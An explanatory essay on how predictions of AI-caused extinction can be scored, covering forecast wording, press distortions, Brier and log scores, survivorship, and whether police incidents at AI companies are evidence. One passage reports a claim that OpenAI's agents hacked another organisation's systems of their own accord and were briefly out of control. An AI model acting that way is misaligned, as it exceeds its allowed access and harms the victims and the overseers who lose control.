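# Can short-term events such as police activity show whether a prediction that AI will end the world was right?

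## What predictions that AI will end the world actually say

A catastrophe forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill all or a large share of humanity, or permanently remove human control. Such forecasts have circulated for years, but they reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned in a series of posts on X. Coxon was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the posts received more than 150 million views within two days.

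People tend to judge a forecast like this by the news. Suppose someone predicts that AI will end the world, and reporters then see police cars outside an AI company's office. One person takes this as a sign that the prediction is coming true. Another sees that everyone is still alive that evening and concludes that the prediction was wrong. Neither has checked what the forecaster said, and the second has assumed a one-day deadline that the forecaster may never have set.

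A forecast is a statement about the future definite enough for someone to check, usually with a probability and a time limit. "The trains are getting worse" is too vague to be a forecast, but "there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's 8:15 will arrive more than ten minutes late" is one. A forecast's horizon is the period within which the event is supposed to happen, in this case tomorrow morning. Resolution is the ruling, under criteria fixed beforehand, on whether the event happened. For example, two friends betting on the train could agree the night before that the station's arrival board decides.

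The base rate is how often an event of a given kind happens anyway. If the 8:15 train ran late on 12 of the last 100 weekdays, the base rate is 12%, and a friend who predicted one late train this month has shown very little, because most months contain at least one. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the platform is packed at 8:20 on 90% of the days when the train is late and 30% of the other days, the ratio is 3. Seeing a packed platform then triples the odds of a late train, from 12 against 88 to 36 against 88, which raises the chance from 12% to about 29%. A dog on the platform is equally probable whether or not the train is late, so its ratio is 1 and seeing it doesn't change the chance of a late train.

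Police visit companies because of protests, threats, thefts and false alarms. Police cars outside an office are evidence that an AI catastrophe has begun only to the extent that they are more likely to be there if one is under way than if not.

### Five forms of forecast

The easiest prediction to judge is a flat statement with a date, such as "AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2030." It is false if anyone is alive on 1 January 2031. It could come true before then, but nobody would be left to confirm it, so people could only ever confirm that such a prediction had failed. This limits what we can conclude from the remark that all such predictions have been wrong so far. The statements that caused the stir in September 2026 did not have this form, though many readers thought they did.

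Coxon's prediction was weaker, saying only that something "could" happen. In the text printed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That sentence contains two claims. The first is about what people in the industry believe, and anyone could test it that same week by asking them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that AI developers think their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that senior employees tend to worry more. Three people from one company are a small sample, and they chose to speak, but their statements are the right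 kind of evidence for a claim about belief, unlike police activity.

The other claim, that AI could in fact kill everyone by the end of the decade, is hard to test because "could" fits a probability of 50% and also one of 0.01%. Extinction would confirm it, but survival into 2031 would not contradict it, just as a safe drive home does not contradict the remark that the brakes could have failed. A reason to think extinction was never possible in that time, such as AI progress stalling in 2027, would count against it. The deadline is also unclear, since some people end the decade with 2029 and others with 2030.

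Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and immediately added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The natural reading is that he sees a greater than one in ten chance that AI kills every human by September 2036. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes the rest of the post, in which he called the risk from present models low and said his worry was superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems).

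Hubinger's forecast gives extinction by 2036 a probability of more than 10%, which leaves up to 90% for survival. If people are alive in 2036, that will be slight evidence against the forecast but will not refute it. Survival would favour someone who had said 1% over Hubinger by a likelihood ratio of at least 1.1 (99% divided by 90%). Extinction would favour Hubinger by at least ten to one, but nobody would be alive to observe it. One quiet week before then is almost no evidence either way. The forecast also cannot be scored without asking Hubinger for a specific number, because 11% and 90% both satisfy ">10%".

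People who doubt that AI will end the world can be just as vague. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun says any estimate of the odds is a wild guess and calls the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", without giving a number or a time period.

Probabilities are more useful when they cover shorter periods. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would end ordinary life, with people "dead or enslaved" or caught up in collateral damage such as released bioweapons and major wars. That year ends in November 2027, and survivors could judge most of the ways in which the prediction might come true. If ordinary life continued, that would count against the prediction, but only about as much as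 a dry day counts against a forecast of a 20% chance of rain.

The best-known recent forecast of AI catastrophe is conditional. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predict that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if any group builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that beats every human at almost every mental task. They add, of superintelligence, that "its creation can yet be prevented".

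Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods "remotely like" today's. Another year without superintelligence is therefore no evidence against them, just as someone who never drinks antifreeze does not disprove the warning on the bottle. The prediction would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence by roughly present methods and people went on living alongside it, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify for how long. A fair test would also need an agreement beforehand on which machines count as superintelligent and which methods count as "remotely like" today's. Otherwise a defender could say afterwards that a harmless machine was not a real superintelligence, and a critic could count a machine that was merely clever.

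Until someone builds a superhuman AI, only indirect evidence bears on the claim that building one would end the world. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Experiments and incidents can change opinion on each question. Kraus considers the claim unproven, but also thinks it "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

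Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when superintelligence will be developed. On the book's website, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones and count the date as hard. They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first test was six years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, does offer a guess about timing. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI says it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. If twenty years pass without superintelligence, that guess will look bad, but this will not count against the prediction that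 superintelligence would end the world if someone built it.

Yudkowsky has not always made his predictions conditional. Kraus reports that he once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. This prediction covers Roose's lifetime, so his death from any other cause would be strong evidence against it.

The last kind of prediction says that AI will end the world but gives no date. Members of the protest group Stop AI have carried posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL", and Wennerberg credits them with making the point clearly. This forecast is almost impossible to check. Extinction by AI would confirm it at any time, but no year without a catastrophe can refute it, because believers can always answer "not yet" and take any police raid or hack as the beginning. The opposite claim, in the Reason magazine headline *Superintelligent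 AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, is also hard to check. Each year without a catastrophe is consistent with it but supports it only slightly, and only the catastrophe itself would show it to be wrong. Either line may be a fair summary of an argument, in which case the argument needs examining.

### How a retelling changes the form

Reporters and reviewers have to shorten these statements, and the part they drop is often the part that decides how to judge them.

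Within days, others had restated Hubinger's post in different ways. He had written "we" when saying that extinction was possible and "I personally" when giving the probability and the ten-year timeframe. The summary under the headline of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* combines the two into the claim that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. Taken literally, PinkNews' headline *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives a chance of more than 10% that extinction is possible. That is a far weaker claim than a chance of more than 10% that it happens, although most readers probably understood it as he meant it. The title of Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* calls the post a threat, but Hubinger was stating what he feared, not what he intended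 to do.

News coverage also dropped attribution and hedges from Coxon's sentence. A Fortune headline presented the belief he had attributed to AI's builders as his own. The headline of International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* kept "fear" and "could" but gave the end of the decade as 2030. Axios opened its story by saying that three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade", although Hubinger had spoken of the next ten years and Marks of "the next few years". The line under the title of The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* describes the industry as holding a doomsday gun and "warning us it will go off soon", replacing "could" with "will". Coverage can also weaken a warning. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) describes Coxon as wanting to keep "superhuman"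 systems from escaping their makers' control, but does not mention that he had written about everyone dying.

The 2025 book has also been misreported. The reviewer in Reason writes that Yudkowsky and Soares believe research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these will inevitably kill everyone. This is partly right, since the two do expect someone to build superintelligence at some point. But they also call for a halt, which would make no sense if they thought the outcome inevitable. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) summarises the book together with *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which extinction was only one of the outcomes. He reports them as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete "within the next decade". This leaves out the condition that someone must first build superintelligence, and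 adds a date that Yudkowsky and Soares had expressly declined to give.

Someone who misremembers these predictions as "AI researchers said we would all be dead by 2030" will feel entitled to declare Hubinger wrong on 1 January 2031, when his prediction still has more than five years to run. They will also feel entitled to declare the book wrong, whether or not anyone has built a superintelligence.

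### Extinction, catastrophe with survivors, loss of control

People who predict that AI will end the world may mean different outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left. A catastrophe with survivors might kill a tenth of humanity or nine tenths. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that run things, and it could in principle happen without anyone dying.

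People in the field often use one term, "p(doom)", for all three, meaning a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios notes that some who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so the published figures are not directly comparable. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The two may not disagree, because a person can consistently put 25% on some very bad outcome, including extinction, and 10% on extinction alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, but has also said that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

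In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) compares Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", and 10% when the question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The 10% is close to Hubinger's number, as Nolan says, but it covers a wider set of outcomes, and Nolan mentions no ten-year limit on it.

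People can also misjudge a prediction if they confuse loss of control with extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "then most people could die". If they lost control permanently but nobody died, his main forecast would have come true, but people who remembered only the word "extinction" would probably call him wrong.

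It is easier to make the reverse mistake of treating an alarming incident as confirmation of the prediction. Coxon pointed to an incident in the summer of 2026 in which, he said, OpenAI's agents had hacked into another organisation's systems "entirely of their own accord". OpenAI did not control the agents for a time, but that falls well short of humanity permanently losing control, and further short of extinction. Coxon made the same distinction, telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

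He also told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to International Business Times, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". This describes a possible loss of control by the end of December 2027, and it will be hard to judge whether it was right. Neither a healthy population nor another hack would settle that. Someone would have to specify beforehand which systems matter, who must have lost the power to stop them, and for how long.

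## How a probability of catastrophe is scored, year by year

Suppose three people settle the questions Coxon's remark leaves open by agreeing on what would count as an AI catastrophe and on a ten-year horizon. They then give probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 95%. Real forecasters differ at least this much. Hubinger's figure is a little over 10% at the lowest, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of such numbers, puts Yudkowsky at roughly 95 to 100% and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. Now suppose the ten years pass without a catastrophe.

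The zero–one score gives a forecast 0 if it was on the correct side of 50% and 1 if it was not. This matches how most people would judge the three forecasters, with the 95% forecaster wrong and the other two right. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that a score of this kind cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%. If no catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% both score 0, although one is a hundred times the other, and forecasts of 51% and 95% both score 1.

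A single outcome can prove a forecast right or wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 1. The 95% forecaster allowed a one in twenty chance of survival, so survival would not prove that forecast wrong. Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would show that a 30% chance of doom was wrong. No single outcome would, and the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. People trust weather forecasts anyway because they can check calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days that had a 30% forecast, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be checked over many forecasts, and nobody can compile such a record for human extinction.

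Calibration is also not enough. If the 8:15 train runs late 12% of the time, someone who gives it a 12% chance of being late every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to leave the house. Someone who looks at the platform first, and says 29% when it is packed and 2% when it is not, is equally well calibrated and much more informative. Scoring rules measure both calibration and informativeness.

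### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit. The three forecasters would score as follows.

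| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 95% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 2.996 | 0.051 |

The difference is squared because scoring by the plain difference would encourage people to lie. Suppose someone believes that the chance of an event is 10%. If they say 10%, the plain difference will be 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 the other nine times, which averages 0.18. If they say 0, it averages 0.10, which is a better score. Anyone who wants a good score will therefore report 0 whenever they believe the chance is below 50%.

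A scoring rule is "proper" if honest probabilities give the best expected score, and the Brier score passes this test. Let p be the true probability and q the stated one. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². So the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. If the true probability is 10%, saying 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, and saying 0% or 20% gives 0.10. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows by the same kind of calculation that the log score is also proper.

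The guarantee holds only on average. Serafini and colleagues warn that the score from any finite set of observations can be far from its average, and a single forecast provides only one observation. If the true chance of catastrophe were 10%, the 0.1% forecaster would still get the better score nine times out of ten.

### Very small probabilities

The two scores differ most on rare events, because the Brier score depends on the absolute gap between two probabilities and the log score depends on their ratio. If the catastrophe happens, the 0.1% forecaster and someone who said one in a million get nearly the same Brier score, 0.998 and 0.999998, but their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score for people who care about distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones, as anyone assessing extinction risk should.

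The proof also implies that, when the true probability p is below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2p. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a true chance of one in ten. On average, a forecaster who calls it impossible scores better than one who says 25%, even though the "impossible" event happens about one time in ten. Jewson thinks this absurd and wants meteorologists to drop the Brier score. That seems too strong, since forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe, and the problem only affects the ranking of two mistaken forecasts. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) argues instead that the choice of score depends on the situation, and favours the log score for a rare event such as drought in Britain.

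Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0 gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens, and no later success can repair it. Some people find this too harsh, and scorers often cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that a cap breaks the guarantee that honest forecasts score best on average. Suppose the score treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. The 0.1% forecaster would then do better to say 0, because the penalty would be the same if the catastrophe came and the score would be slightly better if it did not.

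### Ten quiet years, one at a time

To score a ten-year forecast each year, we need to convert it to a yearly risk. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years is then about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9. A 95% risk over ten years is about 26% a year, because 0.741 to the tenth power is about 0.05. The 0.1% forecaster's yearly risk is about one in ten thousand.

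One year of survival therefore had a probability of 0.9895 under the 10% forecast and 0.741 under the 95% forecast. Dividing the probability of surviving the year under the 0.1% forecast by each of these gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the 0.1% forecast.

| Quiet years | Probability under 10% | Probability under 95% | Favours 0.1% over 10% by | Favours 0.1% over 95% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
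| 1 | 0.9895 | 0.741 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.407 | 1.03 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.224 | 1.05 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.11 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Someone who initially gave each of the three forecasters a third of their confidence would have shifted only slightly after one year without a catastrophe, to 37% for the 0.1% forecast, 36% for the 10% forecast and 27% for the 95% forecast. After ten years the split would be about 51%, 46% and 3%. The 95% forecast would be nearly ruled out, but the 10% forecast would be almost as credible as the 0.1% forecast.

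Cosmos Institute claims that no observation could settle a disagreement between someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% and someone who puts it at 50%. This is true if neither gives a date. If both mean the same ten years, survival is ten times as likely under the 50% forecast as under the 95% one, so surviving that decade would be substantial evidence for the 50% forecast, though not proof.

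The log score fits this way of counting exactly. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the sum of a forecaster's log scores measures how probable they said the whole series of outcomes was. The 95% forecaster's score for one quiet year is 0.2996, and ten of those make 2.996, the same as the score for the whole decade. The difference between that and the 0.1% forecaster's 0.001 is the logarithm of the twenty-to-one ratio in the table. Brier scores do not add up in this way. Ten yearly Brier scores for the 95% forecaster total 0.67, while a single score for the decade is 0.9025, so the penalty depends on how the scorer divides the question into periods.

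A prediction that AI will certainly end the world by a given date gives survival a probability of zero, so a single survivor after that date refutes it and makes its log score infinite. Survival would cast doubt on a 95% forecast but not refute it. Even a 99% forecast for a ten-year period would not be refuted if the ten years passed without catastrophe, though the evidence would favor a 0.1% forecast over it by about a hundred to one.

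The stated risk should also fall as less time remains. Halfway through the decade, a forecaster who started at 10% should put the chance of catastrophe in the remaining five years at about 5%, even if nothing has shaken their original view. Critics would be wrong to present a lower number in 2031 as an admission of error.

### Whether survival counts as evidence at all

Some writers doubt that humanity's survival is evidence against a forecast of extinction. Nobody can observe their own species' extinction, so anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, made this point about natural disasters that could destroy the Earth, and argued that the planet's long history is therefore a poor guide to how common they are. If the same reasoning held for AI forecasts, humanity's survival to the end of the decade would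 not count against the 95% forecaster.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that people can treat a history without catastrophes as evidence that catastrophes are rare, even if they could not have survived one. Thomas imagines that a supervolcano on Earth may erupt before each generation, and that any eruption would kill everyone there. Jack belongs to a late generation and knows that there has been no eruption. Jill lives safely on Mars and would have been alive to see an eruption on Earth. Jill should clearly conclude that eruptions are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times should conclude that it hardly ever lands heads. Thomas argues that Jack should conclude the same, because what he should believe depends on the evidence he has, not on whether he could have had different evidence.

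The opposing view compares this to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where a catch of only large fish doesn't show how many small ones the pond contains. Thomas replies that Jack has further evidence because he belongs to such a late generation, which would be very improbable if fatal eruptions were common. This seems right, and people reason this way in ordinary life. A man who is still alive ten years after his doctor gave him a 95% chance of dying within that time has reason to question the doctor's estimate, even though he could never have observed the other result.

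### Evidence that nobody could collect

If survival counts as evidence, it always favours the lower forecast. A catastrophe within the decade would favour the 10% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by 100 to 1, and the 95% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by 950 to 1, but after an extinction nobody would be left to calculate these ratios.

Suppose the true probability that AI kills everyone is 10%, and compare a forecast of 10% with one of 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that people survive, and survival favours the 0.1% forecast by 1.11 to 1, even though it is wrong. A catastrophe would favour the 10% forecast by 100 to 1, but nobody would be left to see the result. Quiet years therefore slowly add evidence against a high forecast even when it is correct, and the only evidence survivors can see in its favour is indirect, such as experiments and incidents.

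In *Against learning from dramatic events*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines someone undecided between two theories about pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. One theory gives a 33% chance of such a pandemic per decade, the other 10%. A decade without one moves this person from 50–50 to 42–58, in favour of the lower risk. A decade with one moves them to 76–24, in favour of the higher. As with AI extinction, the event is stronger evidence than its absence, but people survive a pandemic and can learn from it. The same is true of AI catastrophes short of extinction, so forecasts of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity are easier to score fairly than forecasts of extinction.

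The asymmetry also means that the Brier score no longer rewards honest forecasts. The proof that it is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, averages over both outcomes, but nobody could score a forecast after extinction. If only survivors give scores, a forecast of q always scores q², which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 0. The log score is also lowest there. Someone who privately believed in a 10% chance of extinction, and cared only about their reputation among people alive later, would do best to say that extinction was impossible.

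*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem known in weather and economic forecasting. The public usually checks forecasts only after something terrible has happened, so "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The paper simulated one forecaster who made the best possible estimates and another who added 2.5 to each of them. Over all cases, the exaggerator's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. But on the highest 5% of observations, the exaggerator had the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) gives recent examples of studies that still compare weather models only on cases where an extreme event occurred.

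A person who predicts financial crises gains by exaggerating because, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) puts it, if the crisis never comes, nobody evaluates the forecast and "no harm is done". But people can evaluate a prediction of extinction only if extinction did not happen. The rule against both distortions is to score every forecast when its horizon ends, whatever the outcome, but nobody would be left to score a prediction of extinction that came true.

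Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scoring pushes forecasters to overestimate rare dangers instead. They point out that the penalty for overestimating a rare danger is very small, while the log score's penalty for underestimating it has no limit, so an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. This is a fair worry for rare events that people survive, and they calculate that even a very long record would not expose someone who habitually gave tiny risks a probability of 1%. After extinction, though, nobody would be left to impose the penalty, and they themselves doubt that forecasters respond to scores that will not arrive for decades.

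Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the average of their range, not its top. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should therefore say 5.05%, about fifty times the lower figure. This helps explain how a person who finds the sceptics quite convincing can still give a number that sounds alarmist.

### When the risk comes late

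The single-year figures all assumed that the risk is the same every year, but few people who worry about AI believe that. Hubinger, for example, worries much more about superintelligence than about present models. On that view, the early years of the decade are nearly safe, and most of the danger comes after somebody builds a much more capable system.

Suppose the 95% forecaster expects most of the risk to come late, and puts it at 0.1% a year for seven years and about 63% a year for the last three. The total is still 95%. Under a constant risk, seven years without a catastrophe would favour the 0.1% forecaster by about 8 to 1. Under the late schedule, they favour the 0.1% forecaster by only 1.006 to 1. The ratio then rises to 2.7 after the eighth year, 7.4 after the ninth and 20 after the tenth, the same final ratio as under a constant risk.

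The estimated chance of a catastrophe can depend more on how people spread the risk over time than on anything they have observed. Sepulveda-Jimenez used several models of how the danger changes to estimate the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The typical estimate ranged from about 1% to about 49%, and nearly all of the difference came from the choice of model.

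Years without a catastrophe can even make a reasonable person more worried. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. When you pass the one-mile point and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%, although nothing bad has happened and you will probably be fine. A person who fears superintelligence is in a similar position if AI keeps improving with no sign of a halt. But someone in the boat whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% at the one-mile point has either learned something else or was not serious about the 8%.

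"The risk comes later" can be a legitimate reply to a critic who notes that nothing has happened yet, or it can be an excuse, depending mostly on whether the forecaster said so beforehand. A forecaster who publishes the late schedule at the start, preferably as ten yearly numbers, has committed to a heavy loss in the last three years if nothing happens, and critics have no grounds for counting the first seven against the forecast. A forecaster who published a constant yearly risk and says after seven quiet years that the danger was always at the end is still 8 to 1 down, despite the new schedule. Often the forecaster gave only a total for the decade, in which case critics cannot assume the risk was constant, but the forecaster is still held to the total when the decade ends.

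A forecaster who accepts early evidence in only one direction is also making an excuse. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." This breaks the rules of probability. Suppose an alarming experiment had a 90% chance of occurring by now if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it is not. If it has occurred, that favours the danger being real by 1.5 to 1. If it hasn't, that must count as evidence against the danger, by 4 to 1 (40% against 10%). Someone who says that nothing before superintelligence can test their view can't count the experiment as support either.

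In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. But they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it predicts nothing about earlier systems, and they object that the two nevertheless cite the misbehaviour of present models as support. The three have a stake in the matter, because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good defence on timing, because they stated their condition beforehand, in the title of their book. The criticism about misbehaviour has more force, unless they can say which results from present models would have counted against their theory.

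Sceptics have the same kind of obligation. Carlsmith shows that forecasters should see at most a one in x chance that their probability will ever grow x times larger. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% must therefore be at least 99% sure that nothing, including the behaviour of future AI systems, will ever raise their estimate to 10%. A sceptic who can easily imagine being frightened by the next generation of models has stated too low a number, and can correct it now. Carlsmith had to correct his own forecast in this way. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would feel about 92% sure of being safe when he saw such machines. He decided that he would not feel that safe, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

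## Police activity, attacks and AI incidents as evidence

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to WIRED, an internal message warned that a man from Stop AI, a group whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Shortly before 11 a.m., police had received an emergency call about a man making threats near the building. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later wrote that there was no indication of "active threat activity".

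Stop AI said that the man, one of its co-founders, had assaulted another member that week and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he missed a court hearing on the day of the lockdown, that a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and that police were still looking for him in early December 2025. On a podcast the year before, he had said that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon".

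In a second, more serious case, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the early hours of 10 April 2026 and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors say that after the fire he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his writings warned of "impending extinction". Two days after the fire, two other people allegedly shot at the house from a car. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether they were targeting Altman.

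The Texan faces two counts of attempted murder, other state charges and separate federal charges, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. On 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. No court had yet ruled on the charges.

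The writings about "impending extinction" make it very likely that their author believed the prediction, since few people write that way unless they fear it. Both cases also show that AI companies attract threats. But people have acted desperately on false beliefs as well as true ones, so a frightened believer is about as likely to appear if the prediction is false as if it is true. None of the reports suggests that either man in these cases knew anything about AI that was not already public. Hubinger's fear is at least slight evidence for the prediction, because he works with the systems he fears.

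The cases are equally poor evidence against the prediction. In a Techdirt article, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt treats the lockdown as a warning about "doomer rhetoric" and argues that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. She may well be right, and that is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. True claims can also have harmful effects, as when an accurate report that a bank is insolvent starts a run on it.

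### What a police call-out is worth

Police have gone to OpenAI's offices repeatedly. Techdirt lists blockades of the entrance or the road outside on three days in September and October 2024, for which activists later stood trial, and arrests at the doors in February 2025. Adding the lockdown and the threat to the headquarters in April 2026 gives a rough count of six incidents in nineteen months. If incidents continued at random at that rate, about 98% of years would have at least one. The count covers only one company and only incidents that made the news.

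Many of the grievances behind such incidents have nothing to do with extinction, so there would be police activity around the AI industry even if nobody had predicted that AI will end the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions artists angry that companies trained AI on their work, workers afraid for their jobs and towns worried about electricity and water. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers".

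A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event supports a forecast. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe forecast a 10% chance of being true, and the probability that police will go to some AI company's office during the year is 0.95 if the forecast is true and 0.90 if it is false. All three numbers are invented. The first probability is slightly higher because a real danger might frighten a few more people into protesting. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a police visit would raise the forecast's chance of being true from 10% to about 10.5%.

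Suppose the forecast is true in 100 of 1,000 worlds like ours, and police call-outs happen in 95 of those. It is false in the other 900, and call-outs happen in 810 of those. An observer who sees a call-out is therefore in one of 905 worlds, and the forecast is true in 95 of them. Seeing the call-out raises the estimated probability that the forecast is true from 10% to 10.5%.

Police cars on one particular day are much rarer, but they still leave only a tiny chance that a catastrophe is starting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they are twenty times as likely on the day an AI catastrophe begins as on any other day. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years gives any single day a chance of about 1 in 36,500, and the police cars raise that to about 1 in 1,800. Once reporters learn that the police came because of a threat from an expelled activist, the cars are no longer evidence of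 a catastrophe.

### If a quiet day would not have counted

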